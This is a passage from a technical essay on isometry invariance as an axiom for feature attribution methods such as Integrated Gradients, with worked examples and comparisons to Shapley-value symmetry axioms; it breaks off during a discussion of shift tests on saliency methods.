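# Isometry invariance as a requirement on feature attribution

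## Attributions, axioms and distance-preserving maps

A feature attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a pixel in a photograph, a word in a question, a column in a table) a number for how much it contributed to that output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied one such method to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the large numbers fell on a few pixels that looked like lesions. A doctor can use that information, and so can a developer who wants to know why a model went wrong.

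*Riemannian Integrated Gradients* (Costanza and Simpson, 2025) introduced isometry invariance as an axiom for attribution methods. The axiom requires attributions to stay the same when a distance-preserving transformation moves the input, the model and the directions of interest together.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the task with a simple model that multiplies its two features, F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. Suppose we compare this with (0, 0), where the output is 0. Raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so an even split of the credit, (½, ½), seems fair. If we compare with (1, 0) instead, only the second feature changes, so it gets all the credit, (0, 1). The attribution depends on the reference input, or baseline, and means little unless the baseline is stated.

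### Integrated Gradients and path methods

The gradient of a model F lists how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Its entry for feature i is ∂F/∂xᵢ. Attributions read directly from the gradient at the input, perhaps multiplied by the feature values, fail where the model is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit, even though it caused the output's entire change from 0 to 1.

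Their own method, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the ReLU example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in output. For the product model with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α). Both gradient entries equal α, which averages ½, and each feature changes by 1, so each gets an attribution of ½.

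A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually came within 5% of the exact value. They recommend a baseline with no signal and a near-zero output, such as a black image for a vision model or an all-zero vector for a text model. The formula gives exactly zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, a black pixel never receives credit, however much the network relies on it.

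Nothing forces the line to be straight. A path method picks some path γ with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and gives feature i the amount

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( γ(α) ) · γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′ is the speed at which feature i changes along the path. IG is the straight-line case. Take the product model again, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but raise x₁ first and x₂ afterwards. While x₁ rises, x₂ is still 0, so the output does not budge and x₁ earns nothing. Then x₂ rises with x₁ already at 1, and collects the full 1. The result is (0, 1), and the opposite order gives (1, 0).

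All these splits add up to 1 because of the chain rule. The integrands, summed over features, equal the rate at which the output changes along the path, and integrating this rate gives F(x) − F(x′) for any path between the two endpoints. The choice of path affects only how this total is divided among the features.

### Why researchers argue from axioms

For most models, there is no known correct split to check an attribution against. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the tests then in use and found them inadequate. One can scramble the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the model's score drops, but a scrambled picture resembles nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. One can also draw a box around the object in a photograph and measure how much of the attribution lands inside, but the network may well be using something outside the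 box, such as the leaf on which a butterfly sits. If the attributions look odd, the cause could be the model or the method, and the test does not distinguish between them.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) goes further and calls the ground truth for real-world data ill-defined, since a trained network may depend on shortcuts that no human would guess. It instead uses artificial images, with six kinds of geometric shape pasted over backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background does not affect the correct label, so it is reasonable to assume that a good attribution highlights the shape. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also relies on synthetic settings, in which removing a feature does not leave an unnatural input. These exceptions cover only data built for the purpose. On ordinary tasks, the methods disagree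 considerably. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would score 1).

Hence the axioms. An axiom here is a property that a method either has or lacks, and one can settle which by proof, for every model and dataset at once. Four of them are standard:

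- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: the attributions for a model aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- Sensitivity: a feature on which the model does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output on every input get the same attributions.

Completeness gives attributions a unit by making each one a share of the change in output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) explains that linearity is attractive when several models vote, because the attributions for the combined output are then the weighted sum of those for the individual models. "Sensitivity" also has a second meaning in the literature: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement in the ReLU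 example. Completeness implies it, provided that unchanged features get zero attribution, as they do under IG.

Implementation invariance sounds too obvious to mention, yet known methods violate it. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote one function in two ways:

ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) ) and ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The inner parts differ when x₁ is below 1, but there the outer ReLU returns zero in both versions, so the outputs always agree. Yet at the input (3, 1), DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, two popular methods, give different attributions for the two versions. Both pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer using finite differences, which do not obey the chain rule, so the result depends on the network's internal structure. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes more generally that, without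 this axiom, attributions may carry information about the architecture. Isometry invariance is similar in spirit because it also specifies a change of description that should make no difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing as showing that only path methods satisfy all four axioms. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) states the result more exactly, noting that weighted averages of path methods satisfy them too. For the model min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value throughout, while averaging the two paths that change one feature at a time gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", and they add a further axiom about swapped features to single out IG among methods that use one path.

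Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the axioms are too strong, and of those they examine they keep only linearity. They prove that when a model depends on a single feature, completeness and sensitivity alone require that feature to get the whole change in output and the rest to get zero. Linearity extends this to any sum of single-feature models, because the attributions for each model can be added. So every method that satisfies these three axioms gives the same attributions on a linear model. They take this as a sign that the axioms are too restrictive. It also shows that such methods can differ only on models whose features interact, such as x₁x₂, so a further axiom is useful only if it constrains the attributions for those models.

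### The plane and the sphere

An input with n features is a point in a space with n axes. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Costanza and Simpson also allow curved spaces, because a long-standing hypothesis holds that real data lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension inside the space of all possible inputs. Two dimensions are enough to explain the vocabulary, and *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long survey of geometry in machine learning, explains it using the sphere.

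If a flat card touches a globe at one point, an arrow drawn on the card from that point is a tangent direction, meaning a direction in which one could set off along the surface. On a plane, the card and the surface coincide, so people usually don't distinguish tangent directions from arrows in the surface itself.

A metric gives the lengths of these arrows and the angles between them at every point. Formally, it is an inner product g(u, v) on the arrows at each point, and the length of u is √g(u, u). The plane uses the ordinary dot product, and the sphere uses the dot product of the three-dimensional space around it. To find the length of a curve, one divides it into tiny arrows and adds up their lengths. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest curve that joins them. On a globe of radius 1, the distance from the north pole to the equator is π/2, or about 1.57. A straight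 line through the interior would be shorter, about 1.41, but it doesn't count because it leaves the surface.

Geodesics are the curved-space counterpart of straight lines, and the shortest path between two points is always a geodesic. On a sphere, geodesics are arcs of great circles, the circles that cut the sphere in half, such as the equator. Two points on a sphere usually have a single shortest geodesic between them, but all the meridians from pole to pole are equally short.

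Comparing directions at different places is harder. On the plane, "the x₁ direction" is the same arrow everywhere, but on a globe "east" changes from place to place and is undefined at the poles. Parallel transport is the rule for carrying an arrow along a curve without turning it relative to the surface. Along a geodesic on the sphere, the arrow keeps its length and its angle to the direction of travel. The result depends on the route. An arrow that starts on the equator at longitude 0, pointing north, and travels straight to the north pole arrives pointing down the 180° meridian. If it first travels a quarter of the way east around the equator and then north to the pole, it arrives pointing down the 90° west meridian, at right angles to the first result.

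An isometry is an invertible map of a space that preserves its metric, and therefore all distances. The plane has these:

- shifts, which move every point by the same amount in the same direction
- rotations about any point
- reflections in any line
- a reflection followed by a shift along the mirror line

In a flat space of any dimension, every isometry has the form s(x) = Qx + b, where Q is a matrix that rotates or reflects and b is a shift. The isometries of the sphere are rotations about an axis through its centre, reflections in a plane through its centre, and combinations of the two, such as the map that sends each point to its opposite. The sphere has no true shifts, since moving everything eastwards is a rotation that leaves the poles in place. Stretching is never an isometry of the plane with its usual metric. For example, doubling x₁ increases the distance between (0, 0) and (1,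 0) from 1 to 2.

An isometry moves arrows as well as points. For example, an anticlockwise quarter turn of the plane takes the x₁ arrow to the x₂ arrow. Geodesics and parallel transport on these spaces depend only on the metric, so an isometry also maps geodesics to geodesics and preserves parallel transport. Transporting an arrow across a globe and then spinning the globe gives the same result as spinning the globe first and then transporting the spun arrow along the spun route.

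### Invariant and equivariant

If a photograph of a cat is shifted one pixel to the right, with the column that falls off the edge reappearing on the left, a good classifier still labels it "cat". Its output is invariant, meaning that it doesn't change when the input moves. The attributions can be drawn as a heatmap, with each pixel shaded by its attribution. If the cat's ear was bright before the shift, one expects it to be bright afterwards, one pixel further right. A heatmap that moves in the same way as the input is equivariant. If s is the shift, an invariant function satisfies f(s(x)) = f(x) and an equivariant one satisfies f(s(x)) = s(f(x)). Image classifiers often contain both kinds of function. As *Geometric Deep Learning* describes, convolutional layers produce feature maps that move with the image, and a pooling step at the end discards the position.

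(Moving the picture by a pixel is not a "shift" in the sense of the list above. It adds nothing to the pixel values and only hands each value to the neighbouring pixel, so in the 784-dimensional input space it is a reordering of the axes.)

For IG with a black baseline, the heatmap follows the cat as long as the model's score never changes under the move. This follows from the formula. The move leaves the black image unchanged and maps the straight line from black to the old photograph onto the line from black to the new one. Since the score is the same at corresponding points, the gradient for a pixel on the old line equals the gradient for its right-hand neighbour on the new line. The pixel values correspond as well, so the neighbour gets the same attribution.

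Costanza and Simpson's axiom has "invariance" in its name, and the attribution values stay the same, but each value now belongs to a direction that the map has moved. For example, if a picture of a cat shifts one pixel to the right, the cat's ear keeps its values, but each fixed pixel takes the value that previously belonged to the pixel on its left.

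## What the axiom says, term by term

Costanza and Simpson posted their paper as a preprint in March 2025, and Springer published it in the proceedings of Geometric Science of Information, a conference in Saint-Malo that October. They treat an attribution method as a function A(p, u, F), which takes an input p, a direction u at that input and a model F, and returns a number. Ordinary IG reports one number per feature, so u is always one of the axes. Costanza and Simpson allow any arrow of length 1 and write IG as

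IG(x, u, F) = ⟨x − x′, u⟩ · ∫₀¹ ⟨∇F( x′ + t(x − x′) ), u⟩ dt

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product and ∇F is the gradient. If u is the x₁ axis, the first dot product is the change in x₁ and the second is ∂F/∂x₁, which gives back the familiar formula.

A method is isometry invariant if, for every isometry s of the space, every model F, every input p and every direction u at p,

A( s(p), ds(u), F∘s⁻¹ ) = A( p, u, F )

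### The three things that move

The isometry s carries the input p to s(p) and each arrow u at p to an arrow ds(u) at s(p). We find ds(u) by taking a very short step from p in the direction u and applying s to both ends. For a flat-space isometry s(x) = Qx + b, this gives ds(u) = Qu, because the shift b moves both ends equally and drops out.

The moved model F∘s⁻¹ applies the inverse map s⁻¹ to a point and then applies F to the result. Its output at s(p) is F(s⁻¹(s(p))) = F(p), which is the output of F at p. For example, suppose F is an image classifier's score for the digit 6, and s rotates every picture by 180 degrees. This rotation only reorders the pixels, so it is an isometry of the space of pictures. Given a rotated picture, F∘s⁻¹ undoes the rotation and computes the score F gave the original.

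The attribution, a plain number, stays the same. An example with IG uses F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). On the line of points (t, t), ∂F/∂x₁ = x₂² = t², which averages ⅓, and ∂F/∂x₂ = 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which averages ⅔. Both features change by 1, so the attributions are (⅓, ⅔).

Now let s be the anticlockwise quarter turn, s(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, x₁). The input moves to (−1, 1), and the moved model is G(y₁, y₂) = F(y₂, −y₁) = y₁²y₂. Its output is again 1. On the line of points (−t, t), ∂G/∂y₁ = 2y₁y₂ = −2t², which averages −⅔. Since y₁ changes by −1, its attribution is ⅔. Similarly, ∂G/∂y₂ = y₁² = t² averages ⅓, and y₂ changes by 1, so its attribution is ⅓.

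The new attributions are (⅔, ⅓), as the axiom requires. The quarter turn takes the first axis to the second, so the old ⅓ should now belong to the second axis. It takes the second axis to the first axis pointing backwards, so the old ⅔ should now belong to the first. The reversal makes no difference because u appears twice in IG's formula and the minus signs cancel.

Moving only the input changes the attributions. The original F outputs −1 at (−1, 1), so by completeness its attributions there sum to −1, whereas those at the original input sum to 1. Moving the input and the model but keeping the old directions also changes the attributions, since the first axis goes from ⅓ to ⅔.

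The axiom does not include a baseline, but IG requires one. The two sides were equal in the calculation because the quarter turn leaves the baseline, (0, 0), unchanged. They can differ if the isometry moves the baseline.

### Relabelling any model

The axiom compares the explanation of F at the original picture with the explanation of F∘s⁻¹ at the transformed picture. These are different models unless F is symmetric under s, so the axiom does not require F's own heatmap to rotate with the picture. For example, a picture of a 6 looks like a 9 after a half turn, so F's score for "6" collapses and F may rely on quite different pixels.

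In its general form, the axiom is a condition on the method, not on the model. Moving the whole space by an isometry, with the model attached, only relabels the points, like printing a map with south at the top. The distances between towns stay the same, and so should anything the method reports about the towns. The method must commute with the relabelling, so that moving everything and then explaining gives the same result as explaining and then moving the explanation.

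The simplest method that satisfies the axiom is the plain gradient, which gives the rate at which F changes at p in the direction u. Its invariance follows from the chain rule. The map s⁻¹ takes a small step from s(p) along ds(u) to a small step from p along u, so F∘s⁻¹ changes at the same rate on the first step as F does on the second.

A method that always raises the first feature to its final value, then the second, fails the axiom because its result depends on which feature is labelled "first". For F = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. Swapping the two features changes the model to y₁²y₂ and leaves the baseline and input where they are. The axiom now requires the attribution (1, 0), but the method still returns (0, 1).

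Passing the test for two isometries s and t is enough to pass it for their composition, which applies s and then t. To see this, apply the axiom once for each map:

A( t(s(p)), dt(ds(u)), F∘s⁻¹∘t⁻¹ ) = A( s(p), ds(u), F∘s⁻¹ ) = A( p, u, F )

The model on the left is the one that the composed map requires, because the map applies s and then t, so undoing it means undoing t first. Therefore, if the axiom holds for a few simple isometries, it also holds for all their combinations.

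### When the model has a symmetry

For some models and some isometries, F(s(x)) = F(x) at every point x. A score that ignores whether a picture is mirrored is one example. In this case the axiom does say something about a single model. Costanza and Simpson note this for the swap of two features, and the general case is a short deduction:

1. Start from F(s(x)) = F(x), which holds for all x.
2. Put x = s⁻¹(y). The left side becomes F(y) and the right side F(s⁻¹(y)), so F∘s⁻¹ = F.
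3. Replace F∘s⁻¹ by F in the axiom. The result is A( s(p), ds(u), F ) = A( p, u, F ).

Here the same model appears on both sides, and two different inputs, p and s(p), must get matching explanations. For example, rotation about the origin doesn't change F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂². A quarter turn moves (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the first feature's attribution at (2, 0) must equal the second feature's at (0, 2). With baseline (0, 0), IG gives 4 for both.

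If the symmetry also leaves the input in place, so that s(p) = p, the equation shrinks once more:

A( p, ds(u), F ) = A( p, u, F )

Now the model and the input are both the same, and only the direction differs. Any two directions that the symmetry matches must get equal values. Consider the product model x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Swapping the features changes neither the model nor the input, and it carries the first axis to the second, so the two features must get equal attributions. Completeness with baseline (0, 0) makes them sum to 1, and the even split (½, ½), which seemed fair on intuition alone, is the only one left. (With baseline (1, 0), IG gives (0, 1) and the equality fails, because the swap moves that baseline.)

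*Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) separates these two cases for networks that make a prediction about each node of a graph, such as each atom in a molecule. A relabelling of the nodes that leaves the graph unchanged relates the explanations of two predictions if it moves the node whose prediction is being explained, and forces ties within a single explanation if it leaves that node in place. The paper traces these ties to Curie's principle, that a map which commutes with a symmetry cannot break it.

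Equal credit for interchangeable features is only one consequence of isometry invariance, so defending it does not defend the whole axiom. The axiom also constrains the explanation of a model with no symmetry, by linking it to the explanations of copies of that model moved by isometries.

### Shapley's axiom and equal treatment

Game theorists have known both conditions for decades. A cooperative game consists of players and a function v that assigns a worth v(S) to each group of players S, called a coalition. A value is a rule that assigns each player i an amount φ(i, v). In feature attribution, the players are the features, and v(S) can be the model's output when the features outside S keep their baseline values.

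Lloyd Shapley introduced the best-known value in *A value for n-person games* (1953), together with axioms that single it out. His symmetry axiom, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives it in its entry *Shapley value*, concerns a permutation π of the players and two games v and v′. If v′(π(S)) = v(S) for every coalition S, then

φ( π(i), v′ ) = φ( i, v )

Renaming the players renames their payoffs in the same way. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science explain that player i has the same role in the old game as player π(i) has in the new one. Young, who later characterised the Shapley value by a monotonicity condition, also defined symmetry using all permutations of the players, citing Shapley.

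The renamed game v′ is v∘π⁻¹. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) writes it in this way, which makes the parallel with the moved model easy to see:

| Cooperative game | Feature attribution |
|---|---|
| player i | direction u |
| game v | model F |
| permutation π | isometry s |
| renamed game v∘π⁻¹ | moved model F∘s⁻¹ |
| payoff φ(i, v) | attribution A(p, u, F) |

The input p has no counterpart on the left, because one builds the game around a single input and leaves out the others. Xu and colleagues notice a similar omission in the axioms for attribution on graphs. Some of those axioms deal with permuting the game and others require equal credit for equal players, but none requires that relabelling a graph relabel its explanation in the same way.

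Equal treatment is a weaker condition than Shapley's. Two players i and j are interchangeable in v if adding i to a coalition that contains neither always gives the same worth as adding j. Equal treatment requires interchangeable players to get equal payoffs. It compares two players in one game and places no constraint on games without interchangeable players.

Shapley's axiom implies equal treatment. Van Batenburg's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves this by showing that swapping two interchangeable players, i and j, leaves the game unchanged. A coalition with both players or neither is the same after the swap. A coalition with only one of them exchanges that player for the other, and its worth stays the same because the two are interchangeable. The axiom then gives φ(i, v) = φ(j, swapped v) = φ(j, v). This is the derivation for a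 symmetric model, with the swap in place of s.

(The thesis defines the renamed game as v(π(S)), without the inverse. For a swap this is harmless, since a swap is its own inverse. But let three players change names in a circle, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, in a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it includes player 1 and 0 otherwise. Without the inverse, player 3 becomes the valuable one, while the axiom requires player 2 to get the money. Even the Shapley value would fail. With the inverse in place, the proof goes through.)

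Giving interchangeable players equal payoffs does not guarantee that a rule satisfies Shapley's axiom. For example, a two-player rule could split the total worth evenly if v({1}) = v({2}) and otherwise give everything to player 1. This rule always gives interchangeable players equal payoffs. But if player 1 alone is worth 3, player 2 alone is worth 5 and the pair is worth 10, the payoffs are (10, 0). After the two players exchange names, the payoffs are still (10, 0), but Shapley's axiom requires (0, 10).

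Malawski's *A Note on Equal Treatment and Symmetry of Values* (2020) shows that equal treatment and symmetry are equivalent for an additive value if either the payoffs add up to the total worth or players who contribute nothing get nothing. A value is additive if each player's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's payoffs in the two games. The equivalence fails for the rule above because the rule is not additive. If we add the game above to the same game with the players' names exchanged, each player alone is worth 8 and the total is 20. The rule splits this total evenly, although it gave player 1 everything in both of the original games.

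Malawski's result probably explains why so few people distinguish the two conditions. The Shapley value is additive and distributes the full worth, so its axioms characterise it equally well with either version. *Advances in Value Theory* (1990) lists "symmetry or equal treatment" as a single axiom, and *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) credits Shapley with the equal-treatment version. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) uses "symmetry" for the renaming condition and mentions equal treatment as a consequence. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls the renaming condition "anonymity", uses "symmetry" for the weaker equal-treatment condition, and warns that others use "symmetry" for the stronger one. Readers of attribution papers therefore have to check the formula to see which condition a "symmetry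 axiom" refers to.

Equal treatment, or symmetry, also has to be assumed as a separate axiom in the uniqueness theorem for SHAP, a popular attribution method based on the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, claimed that symmetry was redundant given their consistency axiom, which requires that a feature not lose credit when its contributions grow. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample to this claim and restores the symmetry axiom.

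Malawski's theorem covers permutations of finitely many players. It leaves open whether linearity and completeness would close the same gap for rotations, which can turn one feature into a mixture of several.

### Why the swap axiom had to go

Costanza and Simpson first restate the standard axioms for flat space, including an equal-treatment version of the symmetry axiom. If swapping features i and j never changes the output of F, then the attribution of i at x must equal the attribution of j at the swapped input. This is the special case of isometry invariance where s is the swap and F is unchanged by it.

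The extension to curved spaces keeps all the other axioms but replaces this one, because this axiom relies on the vector-space structure of flat space to "swap directions". In flat space, exchanging the first two coordinates of every point swaps the same two directions everywhere. A sphere has no pair of coordinates that works everywhere, so this exchange can't be defined over the whole sphere.

If a globe is reflected in the plane that contains its centre, the point on the equator at longitude 0, and the north-east direction at that point, the north and east arrows there are swapped. But the reflection also carries the point on the equator at 90° east to the north pole, where north and east do not exist. "Swap north and east" therefore describes the reflection at the first point but makes no sense for the sphere as a whole.

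The reflection is still an isometry, and its definition requires only distances on the sphere. Isometry invariance therefore applies to it without reference to north or east, because ds specifies where each arrow goes at each point.

In flat space, isometry invariance also requires more than the swap axiom it replaces. The swap axiom does not restrict the attributions for x₁x₂², because swapping the features produces a different model, x₁²x₂. Isometry invariance requires the attributions for the second model to be those for the first with the features swapped.

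## Permutations, reflections, shifts and rotations in flat space

Software for IG normally returns a list with one number per feature, each belonging to a coordinate axis. The isometry axiom requires the reported directions to move with the input, but a list can represent the moved directions only if the isometry maps axes to axes. Whether IG meets the axiom therefore depends on the isometry and on whether we read IG as a list or as a function of direction. We assume for now that the baseline moves with the input and the model.

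### Permutations

A permutation reorders the features. It is an isometry because the squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per feature, and the order of the terms doesn't matter. IG applies the same formula to every feature, so reordering the features only reorders their attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement than this in 2017. They call two features symmetric if swapping them never changes the model's output. Their axiom requires symmetric features to get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The axiom follows from isometry invariance by the earlier deduction for a symmetry that leaves the input unchanged, because swapping the equal values changes neither the input nor the baseline.

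Equal attributions can also reveal a symmetry nobody knew about. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and several atoms in one molecule got identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. The flawed architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically.

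### Does symmetry single out the straight line?

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is the only path method that satisfies their symmetry axiom. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the idea with the product model x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In the unit square, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and that of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature half, while a path that runs below the diagonal gives x₁ less than half.

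An S-shaped path can also divide the square evenly, so the product model alone doesn't prove the claim. The proof therefore uses a stretch where the path stays on one side of the diagonal. It defines a symmetric function that behaves like a product on that stretch and is constant along the rest of the path, so the two features get unequal credit.

Lerma and Lucas found that the function in the original proof has two conflicting definitions where one feature is low and the other is high. They repaired it but could prove only a narrower theorem than the one originally claimed. A symmetry-preserving path must keep two features equal throughout if they have equal starting values and equal final values. Otherwise, the axiom does not constrain the path. With a black baseline, two pixels meet this condition only if they are equally bright, so the axiom does not constrain the path for most pairs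 of pixels in a photograph.

This leaves room for other path methods. Lerma and Lucas bend the straight line by an amount that vanishes when the features match. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published in its journal version in 2025, has a tidier example for inputs and baselines between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

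The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the diagonal, because both exponents are 1. From (0, 0) to (1, ½), the first feature follows t and the second follows ½·t^(1/4), which rises steeply at first. For the product model, x₁ then gets 0.4 and x₂ gets 0.1, whereas IG gives each 0.25. Lerma and Lucas admit that their example is artificial, and they see no reason to give up the straight line without justification. I think that is fair, but a uniqueness theorem has to exclude artificial methods too.

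Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which drops the condition that the features match. This is Costanza and Simpson's swap axiom with a baseline that swaps along with the input. It does not uniquely determine IG either. The counterexample uses straight lines except between two pairs of points. The path from (1, 0) to (2, 1) goes through the corner (2, 0), and the path from (0, 1) to (1, 2) goes through the mirrored corner (0, 2). For the product model, the first path gives attributions of (0, 2) and the second gives (2, 0), so swapping the features swaps the attributions, as the axiom requires. IG instead gives (½, 1½) and (1½, ½).

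Adding shifts to the requirement rules out this counterexample, because the same step from (0, 0) to (1, 1) follows a straight line. But shifts do not rule out the path with the exponents. Its shape depends only on the squared change in each feature, and permutations, sign flips and shifts all keep each squared change with its feature. So requiring invariance under all isometries that map axes to axes still allows path methods other than IG.

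Papers disagree about whether symmetry helps single out IG. Sarpong and Commey still list it among the axioms that do, but note that such results fix the class of methods in advance. Costanza and Simpson write that every path method in flat space satisfies the axioms, including the one about swaps. Their proof applies the swap to the path as well as to the input and the model, while the other papers use the same rule to choose the path before and after the swap.

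### Affine scale invariance

A change of units rules out the bent paths. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), by Sundararajan and Najmi, lists affine scale invariance as a desirable property and gives the example of a model with temperature as a feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define it as follows. Let T change a single feature from xᵢ to cxᵢ + d, where c is any number except 0. Then

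A( x, x′, F ) = A( T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹ )

If F expects degrees Fahrenheit and T(x) = cx + d converts them to Celsius, then F∘T⁻¹ converts Celsius back to Fahrenheit and applies F. The attributions should be the same in both units. IG meets this requirement. Subtracting the baseline cancels d, so the feature's change is c times as large in Celsius, while the gradient is 1/c times as large, and their product stays the same.

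Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and the 2017 symmetry axiom. (On a monotone path, no feature ever reverses direction.) The argument is short:

1. Choose units in which every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1.
2. These features now start equal and end equal, so the symmetry axiom keeps them equal throughout, and the path is a diagonal.
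3. Convert back to the original units. This stretches and shifts the axes, which turns a straight line into another straight line.

A feature that equals its baseline value cannot move on a monotone path, so it gets zero, as it does under IG.

The path with the exponents fails the new axiom. Doubling the second feature turns the input (1, ½) into (1, 1) and the product model into ½y₁y₂. The path becomes the diagonal, and the attributions change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25).

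The theorem only covers cases in which IG is defined. As Lerma and Lucas point out, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂. The model is symmetric, but IG is undefined along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) because x₁ = x₂ at every point on it.

The theorem also excludes averages of several paths. Baseline Shapley averages over all the orders in which one can switch features from baseline to input, one at a time. According to *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022), it shares affine scale invariance with IG. Unlike Baseline Shapley, IG satisfies proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), IG gives (9, 18), which is proportional, and Baseline Shapley gives (10, 17).

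Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only baseline attribution method that satisfies proportionality and affine scale invariance together with linearity, completeness and a condition on signs. The sign condition forbids negative attributions when no move from the baseline towards the input lowers the output. They concede that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. Apollo Research, in *Interpretability*, instead justifies the straight path by appealing to consistency under rotations.

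### Reflections

Flipping the sign of one feature is the case c = −1, d = 0 of affine scale invariance, which IG satisfies. For example, IG gives (½, 1½) for the product model with baseline (1, 0) and input (2, 1). After the first feature is flipped, the baseline is (−1, 0), the input is (−2, 1) and the model is −y₁y₂. On the line between them, the gradient for y₁ averages −½ and y₁ changes by −1, which gives ½. The gradient for y₂ averages 1½ and y₂ changes by 1, which gives 1½, so both attributions are unchanged.

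If the baseline stays at (1, 0) while everything else flips, the result is (1½, ½). The sum is still 2 because the flipped model also outputs 0 at (1, 0), so a completeness check would not detect the mistake.

A photographic negative, for example, replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, which is a reflection followed by a shift. Suppose a network reads white digits on black, and we add a first step that turns negatives back into normal images. IG gives the same heatmap for a digit in the original network and its negative in the extended network if the baseline changes from black to white. If the baseline stays black, the negative's black strokes equal the baseline and get zero attribution.

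Flipping a feature's axis changes the sign of that feature's entry in the plain gradient. The isometry axiom allows this because the gradient vector is reflected along with the axis.

Swapping two features is also a reflection, in the line x₁ = x₂. Swapping them and then changing the sign of the first feature gives the anticlockwise quarter turn, so quarter turns can change only the order of IG's attributions.

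### Shifts and the constant-shift test

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) tested shifts years before anyone stated the isometry axiom. Saliency methods are methods that produce heatmaps like those of IG. The paper proposed an axiom called input invariance, which requires a saliency method to be sensitive to transformations of the input in the same way as the model.

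Their first network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It had three layers of 1,024 neurons and an accuracy of 98.3%. They made the second network by copying the first, without training it again, and subtracted 1 from every pixel of its input, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. To compensate, they changed the constant that each first-layer neuron adds to its weighted sum from b to b − wᵀm, where w is the neuron's weights and m is the shift.

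The second network is therefore the moved model F∘s⁻¹ for the shift s(x) = x + m. The two networks have the same outputs and gradients on corresponding images. A shift does not change directions, so isometry invariance requires the heatmaps to be identical.

The plain gradient passed, as did PatternNet and Guided Backprop, two methods that look for the input patterns that excite a network's neurons. The results for methods that divide up the output were mixed. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a shift that varied from pixel to pixel, in the shape of a checkered box:

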